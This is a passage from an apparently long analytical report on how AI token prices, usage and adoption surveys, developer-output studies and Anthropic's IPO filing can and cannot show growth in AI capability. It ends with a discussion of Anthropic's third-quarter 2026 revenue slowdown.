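| Block length | Months covered | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
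|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| 7 months | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13 months | March 2026 to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

A longer block takes longer to fill, so the three series start at different times, and the one that shows a fall covers only five months. All the intervals include zero. The first version of the paper reported that the price per task had stopped falling, and Zhu has withdrawn that result.

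The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. These series therefore can't show whether a model used fewer tokens after an update. They also include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach a score, so they can't be used to contradict Emberson and Roodman's 13x figure.

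### Prices that don't appear on the list

All of these studies use listed token prices, but many customers pay a subscription fee instead. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and runs 100 tasks in January and 400 in December, the price per task falls from 20 cents to 5, with no change in the listed price. If serving each task still costs the same, the markup has fallen 4x. A company can also raise the price per task without changing the fee, by tightening its usage limits. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025) quotes an account of start-ups that sell $20 plans at cost to grow, so the fee is a poor guide to what customers would pay.

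Toulouse School of Economics describes menus of token budgets in which customers choose the plan that fits the use they expect, which reveals roughly how much they want. Sales figures for each plan would therefore help show expected use in a way that total subscription revenue doesn't.

Gundlach and colleagues leave out models with a listed price of zero, which they take to be promotions. That is sensible for measuring costs, but people still get capability from free models. If a company cuts its free allowance and some users start paying as a result, revenue rises even though neither the model nor their use of it has improved.

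Launch discounts make the timing of a price fall uncertain. Zhu found one new model listed at three prices at once: a temporary discount price from its developer, a different price on a site that records developers' prices, and a third from the companies hosting it on a marketplace. An index that starts with the discount price will show a rise when the offer ends. Large customers also negotiate discounts, and work that can wait is charged at lower rates. Zhu could not find out whether these discounts have grown, which would mean prices have fallen faster than the lists suggest, or shrunk, which would mean they have fallen more slowly.

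The price of a single product doesn't show the savings from switching to a cheaper successor. If a new model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 can do a customer's existing work for half the money, the customer's price for that work has halved, even if the old model is still sold at its old price.

### Taking the price cut out of revenue

Prices can also help with the revenue problem from the start of the report, provided one knows how demand responds to them. Let *ε* be the price elasticity of demand, and let *A* stand for everything else that affects demand, including capability and adoption. Then

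tokens sold = *A* × *P*^(−*ε*)

revenue = *A* × *P*^(1−*ε*)

Rearranging the second line gives the growth in demand that would have occurred at an unchanged price:

growth in *A* = growth in revenue × (new price / old price)^(*ε*−1)

Suppose revenue triples while the price per token halves. With the elasticity of 1.1 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, *A* has grown by 3 × 0.5^0.1, or 2.8x. The price cut explains very little of the revenue growth, because the extra token sales it causes only just make up for the lower price. With an elasticity of 0.5, *A* would have grown 4.2x, and with an elasticity of 2, only 1.5x.

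Demirer and colleagues conclude that, at least in the short run, there is limited scope for a Jevons effect, in which people use so much more of a resource when it gets cheaper that total spending on it rises.

The calculation needs a price, and two reasonable candidates give different answers. One is the average price customers pay per token, which Demirer and colleagues found to be fairly flat. Their later article, quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reports that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. With a flat average price, the formula removes nothing, even though customers could have bought the old capability for far less.

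The other candidate is a quality-adjusted price like Zhu's. It counts a better model at the same price as a price cut, so the formula removes some of the effect of capability along with the effect of cheaper tokens. That may suit a statistician measuring real output, but someone estimating how much of the revenue growth came from better models needs to keep the effect of capability.

Using a single elasticity also means assuming that buyers treat models as close substitutes. *Tokens Aren't Fungible* quotes Demirer and colleagues, who found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%. Buyers must care about things the intelligence score leaves out, such as reliability or how well a model suits their software. A price cut on one model may therefore increase its use far more or far less than the average elasticity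 predicts.

Companies also choose when to cut prices. If a company lowers its price just before it expects demand to jump, an analyst will attribute the jump to the price cut. If it lowers the price because customers are leaving for a rival, the cut will seem to have had no effect. And when the company has no spare computing capacity, a lower price can't increase sales, so the formula would remove growth that the price cut didn't cause.

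### What happens when a new model arrives

A jump in total use after a model launch is better evidence about the model's capability than a year of revenue growth. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that use of new models on OpenRouter rises quickly and settles within weeks, which is too short a time for the number of firms adopting AI or the supply of chips to change much.

However, the increase has to be in total use. Suppose a new model soon sells 100 billion tokens a day, while sales of older models fall by 70 billion. Total use has risen by only 30 billion. The developer's own sales could still have risen by the full 100 billion if all the lost customers came from rivals. Fradkin found that some launches mainly bring in new users, while others mainly take demand from competing models. Customers could also switch to a new model because access to a rival was suspended, whatever the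 new model's quality.

OpenRouter customers can change models easily, and Fradkin found that apps often use several at the same time. Large firms are slower to change suppliers. In a survey cited by *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), 11% of enterprise teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Such upgrades can come months after a launch, when other firms are also adopting AI for the first time and new data centres may have opened. The jump in the first few weeks therefore excludes these later upgrades, but over a period long enough to include them, diffusion and capacity can affect the result again.

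## What usage and output data show

Most published usage figures cover a year or more, which is long enough for diffusion to affect them. They also measure different things, from how many people opened an app once to how many firms used AI somewhere in their business.

### Users and tokens

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users (people who use it at least once in a given week) in July 2025. Google counts monthly users instead. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 900 million for the Gemini app and more than a billion for AI Mode, a conversational search service. A person who opens a chatbot once a month appears in every monthly count but only about one weekly count in four, so the companies' figures aren't comparable. Neither count rises when someone already counted starts using the product ten times as much.

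Token totals reflect how much each customer uses, but they measure the text processed, not the work finished. An agent that rereads a 10,000-token file at each of 20 steps processes 200,000 tokens. A better model that needs only five steps processes 50,000, so token totals can fall when models improve.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a software company that put no limit on its engineers' AI spending. Between July 2025 and April 2026, average monthly spending per developer on tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856, or about 20x. The number of code changes per developer rose about 1.7x. The 20x probably exaggerates the growth in AI use, because July was the first month of Claude Code records and the figure leaves out Cursor, the tool developers had used before. Even so, token spending was a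 poor guide to the developers' output.

### Firm adoption

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when the Bureau widened it to "any of its business functions". Measured adoption then jumped from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to firms reporting uses in areas such as marketing and finance that the old question had missed.

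*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that adoption on the wider question rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. Single surveys are noisy. For example, the figure fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in two weeks last winter and then recovered.

In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "AI" in the question with "Super Intelligence or SI". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the next survey, while "yes" answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has established that the new name caused these changes. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the fall in "yes" answers is not evidence that firms were giving up AI.

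The measured level of adoption depends even more on who answers and how the surveyor counts them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, reports a figure about four times the Census one.

| What the figure counts | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, in producing goods or services, late 2025 | about 10% | St. Louis Fed |
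| US firms, in any business function, around the turn of 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers, on the job | 35% to 40% | St. Louis Fed |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

The headline Census figure for AI use weights all firms equally, so a two-person shop counts as much as a company with thousands of staff. By October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23% of those with one to four. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use grew between December and May among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Because most firms are small, the headline rate can stay nearly flat while AI spreads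 through the firms that employ most people.

### What people use AI for

AI companies also study their own customers' conversations. For ATLAS, Google analysed 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. Its software summarised each conversation, grouped similar summaries, and matched the groups to official lists of occupations and tasks. In the median occupation with any AI use, people used Google's AI for 21% of the tasks. In non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design, people tried to have AI do a whole task in fewer than 10% of conversations.

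The 21% is a figure for occupations, although Axios' *Google* (2026) describes it as the share of tasks for which the average worker uses AI. If ten people share an occupation with ten tasks, and each uses AI for a different task, AI use covers 100% of the occupation's tasks even though each person uses it for only 10%. The typical worker's share is therefore probably lower than 21%.

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude in a similar way and, according to Axios, has found more automation than ATLAS. The difference may reflect which products each company counted more than it reflects the models. ATLAS leaves out Google's agentic coding tool, its office software and the content of paid developer requests, where one would expect users to hand over whole tasks.

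A single snapshot can't show a trend, and comparing it with later editions will be difficult. Google discards any group of conversations with fewer than ten users. A larger sample would push more rare tasks over that threshold, so the 21% figure could rise even if no one worked differently. Google also plans to add more of its products to the data.

Changes in the mix of tasks can also make total usage misleading. Invezz's *ChatGPT is now used more for personal tasks than work, study finds* (2025) reports that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025. If total messages had doubled in that year, work messages would have grown by only 15%.

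### How use of an unchanged model can double

The usual description of diffusion is a logistic curve. Suppose *M* firms could eventually benefit from a product and *N* of them use it now. Firms often adopt after seeing others do so, so growth depends both on how many have adopted and on how many are left:

d*N*/d*t* = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*M*)

The constant *r* sets the speed of adoption. The solution is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, is steepest when half the firms have adopted, and flattens near the ceiling *M*.

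Take a model that its developer never changes and never reprices. It could be useful to 10,000 firms, 2,000 of them use it now, and each user buys a million tokens a day. With *r* at 0.98 a year, use grows like this:

| Year | Firms using the model | Tokens a day | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2.0 billion | |
| 1 | 4,000 | 4.0 billion | 2.0x |
| 2 | 6,400 | 6.4 billion | 1.6x |
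| 3 | 8,260 | 8.3 billion | 1.3x |

Usage doubles in the first year without any improvement in the model. By the third year growth has slowed sharply, which doesn't indicate a change in the model either.

A better model can raise the ceiling, because it is useful to more firms. The early part of the curve contains very little information about the ceiling. Logistic curves with ceilings of 40% and 100% can both pass exactly through the Census figures of 17.3% and 24.6%. They differ by less than four percentage points a year later (31% and 35%) and by about 11 points the year after that.

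Changes in the speed of adoption are a little more informative. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fits two straight lines to responses to the Census Bureau's old question and finds that growth steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Adoption that follows a logistic curve also speeds up at first, but its slope increases no faster, proportionally, than adoption itself. Adoption on that question rose only from about 4% to 10% over the two years, which isn't enough to explain a slope nearly four times as steep. Something else probably sped adoption up, possibly better models, lower prices or publicity. Poleg describes the date as exploratory, so it would be a mistake to tie it to a particular model.

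### Controlling for diffusion

A company can exclude new customers by following only those who joined at the same time. If January's new customers use 50% more by December, new sign-ups can't be the reason, but those customers have also had a year to learn what the product is good for. To hold experience fixed, the company could compare January's joiners in their third month with September's joiners in theirs. Then the customers differ, since firms that waited until September may have had less use for AI in the first place. The difficulty is that

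calendar date = joining date + time since joining

The calendar date determines which model is available, the date customers joined is related to what type of customer they are, and the time since they joined is related to their skill. A steady trend in any one of these looks the same as a combination of trends in the other two.

Models improve in jumps, which helps separate their effect from users' gradual learning. If customers who started at different times all suddenly do more in the same month, gradual learning is an unlikely cause. A study by He and colleagues looked for jumps in developers' output after three releases of Claude models. They also tested August 2025, when there was no release, and found an apparent effect just as large. Developers were using the tools more every month, so almost any date would have appeared to show a jump.

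Measuring the same task over time controls for changes in what people use AI for. For example, a company could measure how often the same customers accept the model's first translation of a contract in January and again in December. More sign-ups or a shift towards personal chat would not affect that rate. But this method excludes tasks that no model could do in January, where the improvement may be greatest.

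Switching between models removes growth in the market as a whole. If customers send a total of *N* requests, and the new and old models have shares *s*_new and *s*_old, then

use of new model / use of old model = (*N* × *s*_new) / (*N* × *s*_old) = *s*_new / *s*_old

If customers switch to the new model at the same price, they presumably find it better. But market shares measure only relative quality, so they would not change if every company's models improved equally.

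Public data allow only some of these analyses. The Census Bureau publishes averages by size and industry but not individual firms' answers. OpenRouter's token counts allow the switching comparison, but only for a small and unusual group of developers. The best public records are on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, because they show who changed what and when. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million GitHub contributions, so they could track adoption without company sales figures. Outsiders depend on AI companies to publish acceptance rates and use by joining date.

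### From writing code to shipping it

Usage data measure an input to work. Software development also has unusually good records of output. A developer saves changes in small bundles called commits, submits a larger set of them as a pull request for colleagues to review, and eventually packages the program as a release.

He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set itself a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09x.

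To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Starting to use AI accounts for about 12%, and the rest came as developers accumulated experience, although more productive developers would also accumulate more use. Averaged over the months since adoption, the gain was 22%. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet started gave 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level.

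The gap between 1.46x and 2.09x reflects everything that changed across the whole company at once. Better models may account for some of it, since most developers got each new model at about the same time, and comparing colleagues in the same month would largely miss the benefit. So while the study is good evidence that AI helped these developers, it is poor evidence of how fast the models improved.

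Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Reviewing did not keep up, as total pull requests rose 3.1x while the number of reviewers rose 1.5x. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, though some defects take longer to surface.

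Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, using more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools privately. Their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, those that work alongside the developer and those that work alone, shrink at almost every stage:

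| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The number of new apps on the four app marketplaces studied has risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a growing share of the apps found almost no audience.

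### Why output lags capability

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines AI-assisted work *X* from the stage before with human effort *H*, such as reviewing. A simplified version with equal weights is

output = (½ × *X*^(−3) + ½ × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. This low value means the two inputs are poor substitutes. If *H* stays the same and *X* doubles, output rises by 21%. If *X* rises tenfold, output rises by 26%, and even an unlimited supply of code wouldn't raise it further. So once AI has doubled the supply of code, further improvement in coding alone hardly increases the output of finished software.

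Organisational factors also cause delay. In the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output doubled only after about nine months of using AI. The average gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and an uncertain 12% in older ones. Demand can also limit the effect of higher output. People have limited time for apps, so developers could build far more of them, and better ones, without raising total use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang could not tell whether the new apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

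Output records are still a good check on claims about whole jobs. Suppose a company says its agent lets one engineer do the work of ten. If releases rise only 30%, the engineer is not doing the work of ten, even if lines of code rise 17-fold. Either the agent can't do the reviewing and deciding that a release requires, or firms don't yet trust it to. The agent's score on a coding benchmark could still be accurate.

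Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. That is hard to reconcile with large productivity gains across most firms by early 2026. But average use among all the executives, including those who didn't use AI regularly, was only 1.5 hours a week, so the survey is weak evidence of what the models could have done with heavier use.

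### If adoption stopped rising

If the Census figure for firms using AI stayed at 25% throughout 2027, that would suggest that better models were no longer enough to get new kinds of firm to adopt AI, at least at current prices. It would also count against revenue forecasts that rely on wider adoption. It would not show that capability had stalled, because a firm that moves from drafting emails with AI to running its accounts with it answers "yes" both times. Regulation or the cost of reorganising might also be holding back the remaining firms, and a better model doesn't remove either. Several years without growth would be harder to reconcile with a claim that AI could do most office jobs unaided.

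An apparent fall in AI adoption has already proved to be a false alarm once. In September 2025, a chart from the investment firm Apollo seemed to show adoption among the largest US firms slipping from about 14% to 12%. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, adoption among those firms, as measured by a broader survey question, had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October. Meanwhile, the top ECI score had kept rising.

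Rising adoption is equally weak evidence that capability is growing. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms said they planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption had reached roughly that level (Federal Reserve, 2026). Those firms made their plans before seeing the models released that spring. Unless they were expecting better models, the new releases probably weren't the main reason adoption grew.

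## What company accounts show

When a firm starts using AI for more of its work, its bill usually rises, so revenue reflects increases in use that adoption surveys miss. Until late 2026, outsiders had to rely on revenue figures that AI companies leaked or chose to announce. In October 2026, Anthropic published detailed accounts, as US law requires of a company that wants to sell shares to the public.

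### Run rate and recognised revenue

Most headlines about AI revenue give a run rate, typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Recognised revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. If revenue grows steadily by a factor *G* over a year, then

year-end run rate / revenue for the year = *G* ln *G* / (*G* − 1)

A company's run rate is 9% higher than its recognised revenue if it is growing 20% a year, and 85% higher if it is growing 4x a year.

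Anthropic recognised revenue of about $4.6 billion for 2025, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, and ended the year with a run rate of about $9 billion. OpenAI's leaked accounts for the same year show revenue of $13.07 billion (Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*), while You and Bye's figures imply a year-end run rate of about $21 billion. Anthropic's recognised revenue was therefore 35% of OpenAI's, and its run rate was 43% of OpenAI's. Comparing Anthropic's run rate with OpenAI's recognised revenue would raise the figure to 69% by mixing the two measures.

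Run rates are more up to date, but no accounting rule defines them, and a company can wait for a good month before it announces one.

### Who books the cloud company's share

Many businesses buy AI models through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Suppose a customer pays $100 this way, and the cloud company keeps $30 and passes on $70. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and the $30 as an expense, which is called gross booking. OpenAI books only the $70, which is net booking. Both companies end up with $70, but Anthropic reports 43% more revenue from the sale.

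Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, and the fees Anthropic pays to partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. If Anthropic had subtracted cloud partners' fees from its revenue, as OpenAI does, it would have reported about $13.5 billion instead of $16.3 billion, or slightly more than $13.5 billion if some of the fees went to partners other than cloud companies. The choice of method makes a large difference when comparing the two companies' revenue but has little effect on Anthropic's growth. Its revenue was 14 times that of the first half of 2025 by its own method, and would have been 12 or 13 times by OpenAI's.

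### Adding the two companies together

You and Bye combine the two companies' run rates:

| Period | Combined run rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1x |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7x |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5x |

The last figure is annualised, because the actual increase by August was 3.5x.

Anthropic's run rate rose about sevenfold between January and the end of July 2026, while OpenAI's roughly doubled by August. Some of Anthropic's growth may have come from customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI, and that part doesn't measure how much more useful AI became. Adding the two run rates together removes the effect of customers moving between the companies.

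The cancellation isn't perfect, because a customer who leaves Google for Anthropic still adds to the total. Moving a $100 cloud purchase from OpenAI to Anthropic also raises the total, which then includes the cloud company's $30.

Growth may also have slowed, which the 7.5x figure doesn't show. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. Because the dates and amounts of the leaked figures are uncertain, You and Bye warn against taking these calculations literally.

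### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's accounts are in its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before an initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic published the S-1 on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. It sold shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). Listed companies must report every quarter, so outsiders can expect more quarterly results.

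The table below draws on press reports of the filing, including Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* for the early 2025 figures. Several entries come from subtracting one reported period's figure from another's.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
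| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | | 0.94 | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 109% | 1.39 | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 76% | 2.05 | $0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 48% | about 3.0 | about $0.68 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 132% | 3.39 | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 144% | 5.56 | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 47% | 9.86 | $1.72 |

Anthropic's net loss is a poor measure of how the business is doing. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that came mainly from a rise in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. This loss grows as investors value Anthropic more highly. Its operating loss, which excludes changes in the notes' value, was $1.26 billion.

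The filing also helps separate growth from new customers and growth from existing ones. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers it already had a year earlier now spend nine times as much (Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*). Its total revenue over 12 months grew about 13-fold. If both figures cover the same customers and periods, each dollar of revenue a year ago has become $9 from existing customers and $4 from new ones. Existing customers then account for two-thirds of the increase, so new sign-ups can't be the main explanation. Diffusion could still be the main one, since a customer that had one team using Claude last year may have ten this year.

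### Serving customers and doing research

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides the total as follows, using its own estimates for the second and third rows:

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3x |
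| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4x |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9x |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8x |

Dividing revenue by the cost of serving gives Anthropic's average markup, which outsiders could previously only guess at. It rose from 1.1 to 6.8 in a year, or from 1.0 to about 5.7 after subtracting partner fees.

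Anthropic's rising markup is some evidence against the view that AI has become cheaper mainly because markups have shrunk. If a company's prices fall while its markup rises, its serving costs must have fallen faster than its prices. However, Anthropic's figure is an average over a changing set of products. The markup on older capabilities may have shrunk while customers moved to new models with high markups, which would fit the scarcity premium that Emberson and Roodman suggested.

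### Why revenue per compute dollar is not a measure of capability

Anthropic presents revenue per dollar of compute as a measure of efficiency. This figure rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, but the increase does not necessarily mean that each unit of compute produced a more capable AI.

The main problem with inferring capability from the ratio of revenue to compute costs is that the ratio partly measures how far sales exceeded an old forecast. Anthropic links the ratio's rise to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Its compute bill in the spring of 2026 therefore reflected forecasts made between late 2024 and the spring of 2025, when its revenue was a few hundred million dollars a quarter. Because the bill did not change with demand during the quarter, any surge in demand raised the ratio, whether it came from better models, wider adoption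 or a rival's problems.

Such forecasts are likely to be cautious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company buying capacity for 10x annual growth would go bankrupt if growth were only 5x. Buying too little only loses some sales, so companies will tend to buy less than they expect to need. Anthropic reports that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute.

The ratio also depends on how the company divides its compute:

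revenue per compute dollar = markup × share of compute used for paying customers

Suppose a company spends $3 billion on compute to serve customers and $7 billion on compute for research, and earns $6 in revenue for each dollar of compute used to serve customers. Its revenue is $18 billion, or $1.80 per dollar of total compute. If it moves $2 billion of compute from research to customers who are waiting for access, revenue rises to $30 billion and the ratio rises to $3.00. The ratio has risen without any improvement in the current model, and the next model will probably be worse or arrive later than it would have otherwise.

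In the third quarter of 2026 the ratio fell to $1.72, although Anthropic released better models that quarter. Its profit margin also fell, and Anthropic attributes this mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than compute under long contracts.

### Capacity limits revenue

When demand exceeds supply, a company's revenue can grow only as fast as it can serve more work or charge more for it. Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity for agentic work grew 4.6x in a year is a better guide to this limit than the 2.6x growth in raw computing power. If the price per unit of work and the share of capacity going to paying customers stayed constant, revenue across the industry could grow by at most 4.6x.

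OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than either rate for much of 2026. They could do so by renting a larger share of the world's chips, using idle capacity, moving compute out of research, or raising their average price. Each of these has a limit, so growth of 7.5x a year could not have continued for long without faster growth in capacity.

Anthropic's compute shortage is also partly a choice, since paying customers get at most 27% of its compute. It could quickly serve many more people by doing less research. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders can't tell whether a jump in revenue came from new capacity or from a smaller research programme.

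### Compute spending and training compute

Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute grows about 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. The S-1 shows similar growth for Anthropic, whose compute spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times that of a year earlier. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, 4x the spending buys 5.2x the operations. That is very close to the 5x yearly growth in training compute, but the similarity doesn't justify using one to estimate the other.

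Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew faster than its total spending in the first half of 2026. This category includes the final training run, but also experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Spending on those can grow even when the final training run gets smaller, as OpenAI's probably did with GPT-5.

Spending also depends on the price of compute. Anthropic's compute bill rose 78% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If the $5 billion of short-term compute cost 50% more per unit than the company's other capacity, and it used no short-term compute in the second quarter, the increase bought only 48% more capacity.

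### The third-quarter slowdown

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the amended filing reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The fall looks less dramatic compared with the end of 2025, when growth was 48%, because the first half of 2026 was the exception. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.6x in a year.

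Run rates help show when revenue grew. Anthropic's was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July. The company put it at about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*). If each figure is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, Anthropic's revenue was $5.4 billion in July, $5.9 billion in September and $6.8 billion in October. Subtracting July and September from the quarterly total leaves $5.6 billion for August, which is plausible, so the calculation is probably about right.

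On these figures, revenue grew only 9% in the two months from July to September, then 14% in October alone. Even if revenue had not grown after July, the third quarter would have been 41% above the second. The quarterly growth rate therefore mostly reflects increases that had happened by July, and it does not show how little revenue grew in late summer.

**Scarce capacity** is a plausible cause. Anthropic could have met much of the second quarter's demand with capacity it had bought earlier, and then been able to grow sales only as fast as it added more. The illustrative calculation above, in which capacity grew 48%, would fit this well, but it depends on an invented price for short-term compute. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, are some evidence against a simple shortage, because a company that can't serve its existing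 demand has little reason to lower prices. It might still do so if new models need less compute per task, or if it fears losing customers permanently.

The price cuts themselves explain little of the slowdown. Adding back the $600 million would raise third-quarter growth to only 52%.

**Stronger rivals** probably contributed to Anthropic's slower growth. Daily use of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has risen tenfold since early August, and large customers such as Meta and Microsoft have been pushing their staff towards in-house tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also points to the relative weakness of Anthropic's models, with users disliking several Opus models and admiring GPT-6 Astra. However, Anthropic's growth had already slowed in August, before OpenAI released Astra in September.

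The five largest customers held growth back, but sales growth to everyone else also slowed, so losing a few big customers would not fully explain the slowdown. The top five provided about 25% of revenue in the first half of the year and 21% in the third quarter. If their share was also 25% in the second quarter, their spending rose 23% in the third, and everyone else's rose 55%, far below the earlier growth rate of 144%.

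Combined revenue would be a better test of whether rivals took Anthropic's sales, but OpenAI has not published accounts for the quarter. Even a clear loss of market share can have causes other than model quality. For example, Sacra reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

**Customer terms** could have discouraged some buyers. Mowshowitz mentions the data-retention rules attached to Anthropic's Fable models. Anthropic may also have lost sales by enforcing its rules. It estimates that customers who broke them provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, these customers likely include AI companies training their own models on Claude's answers. If enforcement had cost Anthropic 7% of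 its potential third-quarter sales, growth without that loss would have been 58%.

**Seasonality** has the least evidence. Mowshowitz relays claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, but gives no data. A summer lull followed by a jump in October would fit. But in 2025, revenue grew faster in the third quarter than in the fourth. Very rapid growth could have hidden a seasonal dip that year, and one earlier summer is not enough evidence to settle the question.

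The main explanation is probably that the first rush to adopt coding agents was ending. In August, You and Bye suggested that these agents had become good enough to be widely useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and that the resulting surge might be temporary. That would explain why growth was exceptional for two quarters and then returned to its earlier rate across most of the customer base. Companies had also begun to limit their engineers' spending on AI.

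Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. October's growth of 14% makes that less likely, since it would compound to almost 5x over a year, but one month is weak evidence. October was also the first full month that Claude Opus 5.5 was available, and Anthropic says it costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. A better model, a lower price, new capacity and the end of summer could each have contributed to the growth.

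The ECI had risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024, while Anthropic's quarterly growth went from 48% to 144% and back to 47%. The drop in growth therefore does not show that capability slowed.

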